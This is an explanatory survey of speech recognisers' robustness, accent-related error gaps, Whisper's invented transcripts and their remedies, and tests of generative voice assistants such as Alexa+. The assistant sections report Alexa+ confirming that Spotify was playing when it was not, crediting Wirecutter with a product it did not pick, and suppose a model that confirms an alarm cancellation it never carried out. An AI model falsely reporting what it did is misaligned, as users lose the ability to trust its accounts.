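When the only transcripts came from audiobooks, the pretrained model outperformed the supervised one on every kind of recording tested, even when it had ten hours of transcripts and the supervised model had 960. On phone calls, it closed 73% of the gap between the supervised audiobook model and the pretrained model that had phone-call transcripts. But a supervised model trained on five kinds of recording did better than the pretrained model on phone calls and Common Voice, because it had transcripts from both. The pretrained model did slightly better on talks, even though it had never trained on any.

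The supervised models used a different network and lower-quality test audio, so pretraining may not deserve all the credit for these gains.

### Noise, echo and unfamiliar speakers

Whisper was trained on transcripts from far more settings than audiobooks, and it is harder to beat. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers in 114 difficult conditions, including background noise, echo, accents and dinner parties. The first column of results below gives the word error rate on clean speech. The others give the increase over that rate, which the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each condition.

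| Recogniser | Clean speech | Accents | Background noise | Echo and room acoustics | Gatherings, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, large | 8.0 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 40.9 |
| Whisper, base | 9.6 | 30.1 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 63.9 |
| HuBERT, extra large | 8.4 | 38.9 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 69.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 9.7 | 60.6 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 77.3 |

The largest Whisper and HuBERT models are almost equally accurate on clean speech, but accents raise HuBERT's adjusted error more than three times as much as Whisper's. The results for echo and distant microphones are just as worrying, because smart speakers usually pick up speech from across a room.

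Shah and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the training method, though. The public HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers learned to transcribe from audiobooks, whereas Whisper learned from much more varied recordings. Model size matters too, since the small base version of Whisper was as fragile as HuBERT on average. Results from Google's USM also suggest that self-supervision is not the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that USM matched or beat Whisper in many languages with about a seventh as much labelled data, including on speech unlike its training data.

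The ranking reversed under one condition, when Shah and colleagues added noise designed to fool a particular model on a particular recording. The error then rose by 31 percentage points for wav2vec 2.0 and by 54 for large Whisper.

Results on short commands, which are closer to everyday assistant use, are more mixed. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained classifiers on one-second commands such as "yes" and "no". Some classifiers used spectrograms, which show how the strength of each frequency changes over time, and others used features from HuBERT. The table shows the lowest error rate (%) among 40 classifiers for each setting.

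| Features and training audio | Original test | Unfamiliar noise | Common Voice speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms, clean | 2.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Spectrograms, noisy | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| HuBERT, noisy | 1.5 | 6.8 | 2.0 |

Training spectrogram classifiers on noisy audio halved their errors in unfamiliar noise but nearly doubled their errors on speakers from another collection. With HuBERT features, training on noisy audio no longer increased errors on those speakers. The classifiers using HuBERT features did slightly worse in noise than the spectrogram classifiers, but the difference is small enough that picking the best of 40 models could explain it.

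The HuBERT version in that comparison had also been fine-tuned on transcripts, so its advantage does not come only from unlabelled speech. It also takes a lot of compute to run. Large HuBERT has 317 million parameters, while the biggest command classifier had 37 million, and a wake-word model has to be small.

### Accents, dialects and atypical speech

Concern about unequal error rates predates most of these encoders. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues audited recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in wording could not explain it. The companies have since replaced or updated these systems, so the figures no longer describe current products.

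A recogniser can be the most accurate on standard speech and still fail on accented speech. In Shah and colleagues' more recent Spanish tests, NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest error rate on clean audiobooks, at 3.2%, but its error rate rose by about 205 percentage points on accented speech. A rate that high means Canary inserted more words than the speakers had said, a type of failure covered in the next section.

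*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) compared native English and native Spanish speakers reading the same English passage. HuBERT's word error rate was 3.3% for native English speakers and 12.0% for native Spanish speakers, a gap of 8.7 points. The gap was 11.0 points for wav2vec 2.0 and 2.7 for a medium-sized Whisper model. The test had 36 Spanish speakers, so these figures are rough, but they fit the pattern in *Speech Robust Bench*.

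An average hides such a gap easily. Suppose native English speakers say 95% of the words that a HuBERT recogniser receives, and native Spanish speakers say the other 5%:

0.95 × 3.3% + 0.05 × 12.0% = 3.7%

The average word error rate is close to the rate for native English speakers, but native Spanish speakers get 3.6 times as many errors. If each word were equally likely to be wrong, about 21% of seven-word commands from native English speakers would contain a mistake, compared with 59% from native Spanish speakers. Lowering the Spanish speakers' rate to match the English speakers' would reduce the average by only 0.43 points. Lowering the English speakers' rate from 3.3% to 2.8% would reduce it by 0.48 points, so a developer who ranks models by average error rate would prefer that improvement.

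Dialects differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as sound. A recogniser may replace a dialect phrase with a standard one because the dialect phrase was rare in its language model's training data. Atypical speech can differ even more from the training data. A stammer repeats or stretches sounds, and dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the speech muscles, blurs them together. An encoder pretrained on fluent audiobook readers gets little training in predicting either pattern. Unlabelled recordings of atypical speech could provide that training, but developers would still have to decide whether the transcript should contain every repetition or only the intended words.

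### Where the gap appears in the encoder

If fine-tuning caused the error gaps, developers could fix them with better transcripts. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) looked for where the gaps arise. They froze seven self-supervised encoders and Whisper's encoder, then trained a very simple transcriber on each layer's output. One of their two test collections contains voice commands from 1,038 people. They measured the gap as the average distance between each group's error rate and the overall rate.

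Non-native speakers and children had higher error rates even at the first layers. The gap grew from layer to layer and was close to its largest where the overall error was lowest, so a developer who picks the most accurate layer also picks one of the least fair. In speaker identification, by contrast, the most accurate layers were also the fairest.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder on transcripts lowered the overall error but barely changed the gap. Adding a training objective to reduce information about who is speaking in some layers also had little effect on the gap. Herron and colleagues suggest that the bias arises in pretraining and is hard to remove by fine-tuning.

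Their results have other possible explanations. Early layers produce such poor transcripts that the groups cannot differ much, which could account for some of the growth. An encoder pretrained only on French showed the same pattern for native and non-native English speakers, so a shortage of certain English accents in the pretraining audio cannot be the whole cause. Some of the recordings may be harder to transcribe. A more powerful transcriber might also correct errors that their simple one could not, although the researchers doubt it.

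### Why steering did not close the gap

Features inside an encoder reveal a good deal about the speaker. Bourrel and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the recorded sex of speakers from them with a score of at least 0.92 out of 1. This suggests a cheap remedy, which is to shift the features of the group with more errors towards those of the group with fewer:

v = (average features of group T) − (average features of group S), and H ← H + α · v/‖v‖

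S is the group with more errors and T the group with fewer. H contains the features at one layer, and α sets the size of the shift. The recogniser's parameters stay the same.

The researchers searched many combinations of model, group and layer, then repeated 22 of them. In nine, the error fell by more than chance would easily explain, but always by less than 0.7 percentage points. The largest drop was in HuBERT's error for Spanish speakers, from about 12.0% to 11.3%, which closed about 8% of the gap with native English speakers. Even these results probably overstate the improvement, because most of the 22 had looked promising in the search.

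Shifting the features successfully did not guarantee better transcripts. In one wav2vec 2.0 test, shifting the features of men's recordings towards female raised the share that a classifier labelled female from 8% to almost 100% at the next layer, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.8% to 36.9%. By the final layer, the classifier's results had almost returned to normal, so later layers had largely undone the shift.

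A classifier can detect an attribute that the recogniser does not use, or one that is only correlated with the real cause of the errors. Steering also adds the same vector to every moment of the recording, whereas an accent changes particular vowels and consonants. The method would also be hard to use in a product, because the recogniser would need each user's sex, age or native language before transcribing.

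### Adapting to an accent with little audio

Changing the encoder's parameters has worked better. San Roman and colleagues started with a simple encoder pretrained on audiobooks and adapted it to ten English accents, using 7.5 to 15 hours of unlabelled speech per accent. They added layers that rescale the features for each accent and trained these first, then the whole network. They kept audiobooks in the training data because an earlier test showed that training only on new speech made the model worse on the old speech.

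One test measured whether the encoder could tell similar sounds apart across speakers. For example, its features for one person's "bap" should be closer to another person's "bap" than to that other person's "bop". Adapting the encoder to accents reduced the average error from 16.1% to 12.3%. The error fell from 14.2% to 9.0% for Chinese-accented speech but did not improve for American speech (13.1% to 13.2%). Adapting to all ten accents together worked better on average than adapting to each one alone.

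Better sound discrimination should help a recogniser, but the study did not measure word error rates. The earlier results from *Robust wav2vec 2.0* are a reason for caution. Adding ten hours of unlabelled audiobooks to 450 hours of talks lowered the word error rate on audiobooks only from 23.1% to 21.8%, while adding 960 hours lowered it to 13.2%.

The rescaling layers also need the speaker's accent as an input. An accent classifier could supply it, unless the recogniser adapts directly to each user's speech during use. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (He and Beigi, 2026) shows how unreliable such a classifier can be. The paper's classifier, built on a compressed version of HuBERT, was 99.8% accurate on recordings from people who also appeared in its training data, but only 44.5% accurate on other collections. A version tested on new speakers from the same collection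 was about 81% accurate. The original classifier had only four speakers per accent to learn from, so it had probably memorised voices as well as accents.

Adding pseudo-labelled recordings from other sources lowered accuracy on a separate outside test from 42% to 38%, even though He and Beigi kept only labels with at least 95% confidence. The outside recordings included British and Singaporean English, but the teacher could only assign speakers to one of six other accents.

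## Speech recognisers that write words nobody said

Whisper handles accents and distant microphones better than the public wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT recognisers, but it sometimes adds fluent sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. Silence, music and background noise make hallucination more likely because of the way Whisper generates text and the transcripts it was trained on.

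### How Whisper generates a transcript

The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser labels sound frame by frame. For each 20-millisecond slice, its output layer assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank. Software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. The probability of a sequence of labels c, given the audio x, is:

P(c | x) = Πₜ P(cₜ | x)

No label depends on the labels chosen before it, so a silent slice normally produces a blank, even after half a sentence.

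Whisper is a sequence-to-sequence model. Its encoder turns 30 seconds of sound into features, and a second network, the decoder, generates the transcript one word or part of a word at a time:

P(w | x) = Πᵢ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, x)

Each word wᵢ depends on the audio and on all the words before it. This helps with unclear speech, because the earlier words can settle whether a speaker said "pen" or "pin". But when the audio contains no speech, the decoder still assigns probabilities to words, based on the words already written and on whatever text accompanied similar audio in training.

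Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on web audio with accompanying transcripts. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) calls this weak supervision because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate. The OpenAI team removed many transcripts that were in the wrong language or that other recognisers had produced. When the team inspected the worst sources, it still found transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the speech.

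Early versions of Whisper often guessed the speaker's name, usually wrongly. Many of the web transcripts used in training include names, so the decoder had learned to add them even when the sound alone gave no basis for them. The team removed this behaviour by fine-tuning on transcripts without speakers' names.

### Why "thanks for watching" keeps appearing

At the end of a video, a subtitle such as "thanks for watching" or a translator's credit may stay on screen while only music plays. If enough training segments pair music with such text, predicting the text from music lowers the training loss.

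The outputs fit this explanation. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds, after using the clips' labels to exclude voices and music. Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the clips. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". A subtitle credit to the Amara.org community appeared more than 500 times.

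The length of a sound mattered more than its type. The researchers cut or extended 200 recordings and found invented text in 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

Whisper's training did include silent segments, with a special marker as the correct output. The released software discards a segment if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the generated text is below −1. Stock phrases can pass the second test easily. Suppose the decoder gives "thanks" a probability of 0.2, then gives "for", "watching" and the end of the transcript 0.95 each. The average is:

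(ln 0.2 + 3 · ln 0.95) / 4 = −0.44

This is well above −1, so the software keeps the phrase. The first word was a poor guess, but the rest followed predictably from it.

Feeding earlier words back into the decoder can also cause loops, in which each repetition makes the next more likely. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper on recordings in which a sound or phrase repeats a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, Whisper's faster turbo version produced at least 18 times as many repetitions as the recording contained. Large-v3 rarely had this problem.

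A few loops can account for much of a recogniser's average error rate. One Malay version of Whisper had a word error rate of 60.7% on Malaysian speech, but only 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips that contained long loops. NVIDIA's Canary, which also has a text-generating decoder, had an error rate above 100% on accented Spanish, and loops could explain that too.

### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

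Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of hallucination in transcripts of real speech, *Careless Whisper*. They used 13,140 short segments from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They sent every segment to OpenAI's transcription service twice in spring 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand.

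The service invented text for 187 segments (1.4%) in at least one run. Across both runs, 312 of about 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was identical in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 hallucinated transcripts as harmful. Some added violence, such as a claim that a boy described as taking an umbrella had killed people. Others added names, family relationships, illnesses, or text that seemed to come from a broadcaster or website.

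The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses are a likely reason, since on average 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. A larger share of silence also predicted hallucination in a statistical model that accounted for aphasia, age and other characteristics.

The service had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text and a random sample of 250 segments contained one new case. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable inventions. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favours the other recognisers. Zolkepli shows how much this kind of selection can matter, even between related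 models. On clips chosen because large-v3 looped, turbo looped only 17.2% of the time.

### Why published rates differ so much

Word error rate cannot measure invented text in a silent clip, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. In recordings that do contain speech, it counts the extra words but doesn't show how serious they are. If each recording contains 14 spoken words and one transcript in a hundred gains ten invented words, the error rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points.

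Researchers therefore count the share of non-speech clips that produce output, but they define output differently. The next table shows results for the same model, large-v3, on the same collection of street sounds, UrbanSound8K. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any transcript that wasn't empty. Two other papers applied filters based on Whisper's own scores before counting: *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026).

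| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | A clip that passes the standard two-part filter | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after rejecting clips with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% |

Reported rates also depend on whether punctuation counts as output. Zolkepli found words in 61.9% of large-v3's outputs on 42 clips of quiet room noise, but the rate was 100% when a lone full stop also counted. Barański and colleagues ignored punctuation.

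The failure rate also depends on which clips are tested. When Zolkepli searched AudioSet, which contains unedited sound from YouTube, 54.70% of clips counted as failures. In GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but cuts recordings to the parts with speech, only 0.41% did. A developer who tests on recordings cut this way could conclude that hallucination is rare, then install the recogniser in a kitchen where the microphone picks up mostly appliance noise.

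In Wang and colleagues' test, a frame-by-frame recogniser from NVIDIA still produced invented text for 13.52% of the UrbanSound8K clips. Whisper's much higher rate supports the view that its decoder contributes to the problem, but the two models were also trained on different data.

### Filtering the sound or the transcript

A voice-activity detector is a small model that finds speech in a recording so that software can remove everything else before transcription. Barański and colleagues tested several filters on sentences surrounded by unrelated sounds. Without a filter, large-v3 had a word error rate of 104.8%. An older detector, WebRTC, reduced it to 68.3%, and a newer one, Silero, to 8.0%.

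Deleting loops and common invented phrases from the finished transcript gave a word error rate of 17.1%, and combining this filter with Silero gave 6.5%. The reported hallucination rate after text filtering is zero, but the test counted only the loops and listed phrases that the filter deletes, so the remaining word errors are better evidence of how well it works.

A phrase list can also remove real speech. People say "thank you", so Barański and colleagues left such common expressions off their list. This makes the list less effective on UrbanSound8K, where over half of Whisper's outputs were just "so". In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's version of the test, a phrase list lowered the rate on those clips only from 76.08% to 75.41%.

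Voice-activity detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for the Silero detector on one collection of environmental sounds. But in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's test, the detector in WhisperX, a transcription package built around Whisper, reduced the average rate across three collections to 5.24%. It rejected none of their audiobook clips, though a test on audiobooks cannot show whether a detector would cut off a faint or hesitant speaker.

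Whisper's own thresholds help less, and some companies may not have them at all. Companies use software called vLLM to run models for many users at once, and according to Zolkepli, it does not offer these thresholds.

### Changing the model's internal features

Other remedies change the recogniser itself instead of adding a separate filter. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, which determine how much each position in a transformer draws on others. They disabled the decoder's 20 heads one at a time and measured the effect. Disabling the three that contributed most to hallucination reduced the hallucination rate from 99.97% to 24.10% but made speech recognition worse.

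They then kept all the heads and retrained only those three, on 105 hours of non-speech sound with empty transcripts. The hallucination rate fell to 15.51%, and the word error rate on clean audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder on the same data cut the hallucination rate to 0.01% but raised the word error rate to 100%, because the model had stopped transcribing.

Aparin and colleagues instead changed the encoder's features during use, with a more selective form of the steering that did little for accents. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the features down into a larger set, only a few of which are active at once, to find those linked to hallucination. Shifting ten of these at each of two layers reduced the hallucination rate on their full set of test sounds from 86.88% to 27.33%.

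This raised the share of wrong characters in one Chinese test from 9.29% to 59.92%. The researchers think the increase is partly because the autoencoder's training data included no Chinese. Changing only the final layer would have been a better compromise. It gave a hallucination rate of 29.03% and reduced accuracy less in both languages, although the Chinese error rate was still 42.87%.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed part of the decoder's features, a method called projection:

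h′ = h − α · (hBᵀ)B

Here h is a feature vector in the decoder. B contains a few directions that distinguish non-speech clips with invented text from clips that Whisper correctly left empty, and α sets how much of those directions to remove. The gated version removes them only when Whisper's initial no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

The next table gives results for large-v3 in per cent. The studies define hallucination differently, so the reduction within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

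| Remedy | Hallucinations on UrbanSound8K | Word error rate, clean audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads disabled | 99.97 → 24.10 | 2.12 → 3.57 |
| Three heads retrained | 99.97 → 15.51 | 2.12 → 2.19 |
| Steering, final layer | 95.98 → 30.68 | 2.11 → 2.38 |
| Steering, two layers | 95.98 → 19.88 | 2.11 → 3.70 |
| Projection, always on | 76.08 → 0.87 | 4.06 → 12.95 |
| Projection, gated | 76.08 → 2.74 | 4.06 → 6.17 |

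Always-on projection made Whisper reject 10.5% of clean speech clips as silence, which accounts for most of its extra errors. The gated version rejected 2.86%. The gated version's hallucination rate averaged 4.09% across three collections, about one percentage point lower than WhisperX's, but WhisperX had a word error rate of only 2.67%. On these figures, WhisperX's voice-activity detector looks like the better choice unless a device lacks room for a second model.

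The experiments also give conflicting evidence about where the problem lies. Changing three decoder heads removes most hallucinations, but so does changing the encoder before the decoder generates anything. A simple classifier could often predict from the encoder's features which sounds would get past Whisper's filters. The encoder may therefore fail to mark some sounds clearly as non-speech, leaving the decoder to generate a sentence from ambiguous features.

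### Staying quiet without missing speech

Changing a recogniser so that it inserts fewer words nobody said may also make it omit words that somebody did say, and audiobook tests can miss this. Zolkepli tested models for both errors, using sounds without speech and recordings in which a synthetic voice says the phrases Whisper tends to insert. For example, a recogniser should leave "thank you for watching" out of a transcript of music but include it when somebody says it.

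Among five existing versions of Whisper, those that invented fewer words also tended to miss more of these phrases. A Malay version of turbo, whose training included sounds with empty transcripts, produced words least often. It produced them for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3, but it also produced nothing for 58% of the clips in which someone repeated a sound or phrase.

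Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 twice in each of 33 configurations, once on each of two training sets. Both sets included some ordinary speech, as well as noise with empty transcripts. One also contained 22,845 synthetic recordings of commonly invented phrases, with correct transcripts. Adding these recordings reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases when spoken in 32.

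The table shows the results in per cent. The last column is the average character error rate across 58 languages, which, like word error rate, can exceed 100%.

| Model | Words on real voice-free audio | Spoken phrases recognised | English word error rate | Character error, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9 | 69.8 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Malay version of turbo | 8.5 | 41.1 | 10.6 | 168.1 |
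| Quietest new model, no added phrases | 7.1 | 29.2 | 11.3 | 83.9 |
| Best new model, added phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 | 4.1 | 39.8 |

The best new model also reduced hallucination on room noise from 61.9% to 2.4%, but that test had only 42 clips, so failures fell from 26 to one. The 47.8% on real voice-free audio is more worrying. However, Zolkepli had collected those 4,421 clips because a model had already failed on them, so the figure doesn't mean that the model would invent words in nearly half of all pauses.

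Training without the added phrases usually left the English word error rate almost unchanged, but recognition of the spoken phrases fell from 69.8% to 60.2% or less. Wang and colleagues also retrained Whisper only on non-speech sounds and checked speech only on audiobooks, so their method could cause a similar loss that this check would miss.

It is less certain that the particular phrases matter, because removing them also raised the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 47% to 77%, and Zolkepli did not test a set with the same number of other spoken phrases. Both the added training phrases and the test phrases used synthetic voices, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real speakers. Every fine-tuned model also did worse than the original across the 58 languages.

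### What other recognisers may inherit

Developers often use Whisper to write pseudo-labels for other recognisers, including some of the labels in NVIDIA's Granary collection. They usually delete invented transcripts before training. Zolkepli argues that this produces cleaner data but removes the examples that could teach a student model to output nothing. NVIDIA added non-speech audio when it trained Canary-1B-v2, which should help, but adding non-speech audio alone may make a model miss speech.

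Some newer recognisers from Chinese companies have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested several on noise clips that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the clips, and FunASR for 29.3%. The study's own model did so for 4.5%. The study used its own set of clips and did not report a rate for OpenAI's Whisper on them, so its results can't be used to rank these recognisers against Whisper.

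### Medical notes and other records

In October 2024, Fortune (2024) published an Associated Press report on made-up text in Whisper's transcripts and the system's use in hospitals. More than a dozen software engineers, developers and researchers described the made-up passages, some of which were whole sentences. OpenAI had promoted Whisper as nearly as accurate as a human, although Radford and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that its transcripts could be entirely unrelated to the audio.

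A low error rate per segment can still affect many appointments. If each ten-second segment of a ten-minute consultation had a 1.2% chance of containing invented text, independently of the others, the chance of at least one invention would be about 52%, and of at least one harmful invention about 24%. These figures are based on the 2023 service's error rates on research interviews, so they do not estimate the risk in a hospital today.

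Koenecke and colleagues warn that an automated patient note could list drugs that nobody prescribed, or a court transcript could attribute a violent statement to a defendant. They also note that employers use automatic transcripts to score job interviews, where invented text could disadvantage applicants with speech disabilities and might breach US disability law. They did not document actual cases of these harms.

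An invented sentence is harder to catch than an ordinary recognition error. A reader can often work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but an invented drug name may look plausible. A clinic that keeps the recording can check its notes against it, but a voice assistant may act on the transcript before anyone reads it.

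## Assistants built on generative language and speech models

How a voice assistant responds to a wrong transcript depends on the software that interprets it. In Amazon's Alexa+, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri AI, a generative language model now does much of the interpreting. These models can handle requests that older assistants could not, but they get some simple ones wrong.

### Cancelling an alarm in the old and new designs

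When a user tells an older assistant to "cancel my seven o'clock alarm", a recogniser transcribes the sentence, a classifier picks the intent "cancel alarm" from a fixed list, and another model fills the time slot with "seven o'clock". An ordinary program then deletes the alarm and plays a confirmation. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa at Amazon, described the old Alexa as a web of deterministic rules in *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?*, a New York Times review carried by The Star. Engineers had to program each feature separately. Fortune (2025) reported that the old Alexa also took its replies from a database of prepared answers.

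This design often fails when a request fits none of the intents. "I don't have to get up tomorrow after all" mentions neither cancelling nor an alarm, so the user may get only an apology. The classifier can also pick the wrong intent. But if the software hasn't changed, the same transcript in the same situation leads to the same command, so engineers can reproduce the error and fix it.

A generative assistant might handle the alarm in five steps:

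1. The recogniser transcribes the request.
2. The language model receives the transcript, the recent conversation and descriptions of the available tools, and calls the tool that lists alarms.
3. The tool returns two alarms, at 7:00 and 7:15.
4. The model writes a second call, which cancels the 7:00 alarm.
5. The model writes the spoken reply.

The model can choose the wrong tool at step 2 or the wrong alarm at step 4. It can also skip step 4 and still write a fluent confirmation at step 5, so the user wrongly believes the alarm is off. The software usually picks the model's words partly at random from the probable ones, so the same request may succeed one day and fail the next.

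A request succeeds only if every step does. If the steps fail independently, the chance of success is:

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Five steps that each work 95% of the time all succeed only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To reach 95% overall, each step would have to work about 99% of the time. If software caught and repaired half the failures at each step, the 77% would rise to 88%. For the alarm, the software could check by reading the list again before confirming the cancellation.

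### Transcribing first or working directly from sound

The alarm example uses a transcribe-then-reason system, in which the language model receives text. With x for the sound, w for a possible transcript and a for the assistant's reply or action, it works like this:

ŵ = argmax P(w | x), then a ∼ P(a | ŵ)

The recogniser passes on only its most probable transcript, ŵ. If it gives "fifteen minutes" a probability of 55% and "fifty minutes" 45%, the language model receives "fifteen" with no sign that the sound was ambiguous. A speech-to-speech model skips the transcript:

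a ∼ P(a | x)

A model that processes speech directly can use tone, hesitation and unclear sounds, so if a number is ambiguous, it could ask which one the user meant. It will do so reliably only if it has been trained to recognize when to ask. A system that transcribes speech before reasoning about it produces a transcript that developers can check, and it can use any text model, but its separate stages add delay.

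A language model can sometimes work around a bad transcript. In Android Authority's *I upgraded to Gemini for Google Home, but I almost regret it*, a tester asked how long to blanch broccoli before putting it in an air fryer. The assistant transcribed "air fryer" as "Air France" but still gave useful advice. When the tester repeated the question later, the assistant transcribed it correctly but gave a completely different answer. The tester guessed that the first answer had left out the air fryer. The speaker had no screen, so nothing showed that the advice was for a slightly different question. An apology from the old assistant would have been less helpful but easier to recognise as a failure.

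Many speech-to-speech models are also full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak. They have to stop speaking when a user says "no, the other one" but continue through "mm-hmm", a cough or a remark to someone else in the room.

### How Amazon built Alexa+

Amazon says Alexa+ sends each request to one of several language models, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, to balance accuracy against speed. The chosen model can call several outside services in a row, for example to book a table and then text the details to a friend. If a company has no suitable programming interface, Alexa+ can navigate the company's website as a person would. To reduce invented answers, Amazon supplies the models with current material from news agencies and more than 200 other outlets, a technique called grounding.

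Rausch told the New York Times that the system combines more than 70 models. In an early internal demonstration, it took more than 30 seconds to play a song. Early versions could respond to a request for a ten-minute timer with a long essay on kitchen timers. Fortune reported that some Alexa-powered gadgets stopped working altogether in internal tests.

Rohit Prasad, then the head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, said before the launch that hallucinations had to be "close to zero", according to The Decoder's *Amazon's LLM-powered Alexa faces generative AI's common reliability challenges*. He also said Alexa had to work with hundreds of outside services that handle billions of requests a week. At that scale, one error per thousand requests would mean at least a million errors a week. Amazon's technical account gives no error rates, so outsiders must rely mainly on product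 tests.

### What testers found in Alexa+

Several testers found that Alexa+ was worse than the old Alexa at simple commands. The New York Times reviewer had cancelled alarms hundreds of times without trouble, but Alexa+ once did not respond to a request to cancel one. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, a German tester gave a command that specified a lamp and a brightness, and Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. The tester switched back to the old version after a week.

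Other errors were harder to notice. *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (Del Rey, 2025) describes Alexa+ saying that Spotify was playing when it was not, although a device setting may have been partly to blame. The New York Times reviewer asked Alexa+ to add the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, a product-review site, to a shopping cart. Alexa+ named a different grater and attributed the choice to Wirecutter. A model with access to good sources can still make this kind of error if it fails to retrieve the right page or to copy what the page contains.

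Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* (June 2026) reports that Alexa+ described Lake Neufeld in Austria as only a few metres deep, when its depth is 24 metres. When the tester repeated the question in the Alexa app, the answer was correct every time, so a developer trying to reproduce the error could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The same tester set a timer and went back to talking with family, but the timer was later gone. Alexa+ keeps listening for a few seconds after a reply so that users can ask follow-up questions without the wake word, and the tester suspects that it treated part of the family's conversation as a command. More accurate transcription would not fix this kind of error, because the assistant can transcribe speech correctly and still act on words that were not meant for it.

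Alexa+ had mixed results with outside services. Del Rey ordered an Uber without difficulty. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, another tester tried to order an Uber, and Alexa+ got both the home address and the destination wrong. It gave the correct home address when the tester asked for it, so the error probably arose when the model filled in the Uber request. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) summarises a year of home testing in which Alexa+ added an unwanted item to a food order and spent ten minutes trying to book an electrician before advising the user to phone.

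Consumer Reports found that Alexa+ understood a five-year-old almost every time, despite the pauses and repeated words that had confused the old Alexa. It turned on the right lamp in response to "the light over the sink" and started the bathroom fan when told that the room was damp. It also created a working routine that switches on the garden lights when a camera detects movement at night. In Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review*, a tester in India found that it handled mixed Hindi and English well, and did the same with a nine-year-old and a 70-year-old.

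Responses also became faster in the year-long test, with the time to answer a general question or set a timer falling from 10–15 seconds to 3–5 seconds. Notebookcheck still found Alexa+ noticeably slower than the old Alexa on older devices. A delay of a few seconds is probably more of a problem when turning on a light than when asking for a recipe.

### What a product test can measure

In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, David Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it completed about half correctly. This result is more informative than a list of memorable failures because it includes the successes. Chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A larger problem is that Pogue chose the tasks. The success rate could be much higher for someone who mostly sets timers and lower for someone who mostly books services.

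Most reviews don't report how many times the tester tried each command, so a single failed alarm shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Small differences matter for commands people use every day. If the old Alexa handled 99% of basic commands and Alexa+ handled 97%, Alexa+ would fail three times as often. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 770 commands for each assistant, far more than a reviewer can usually try.

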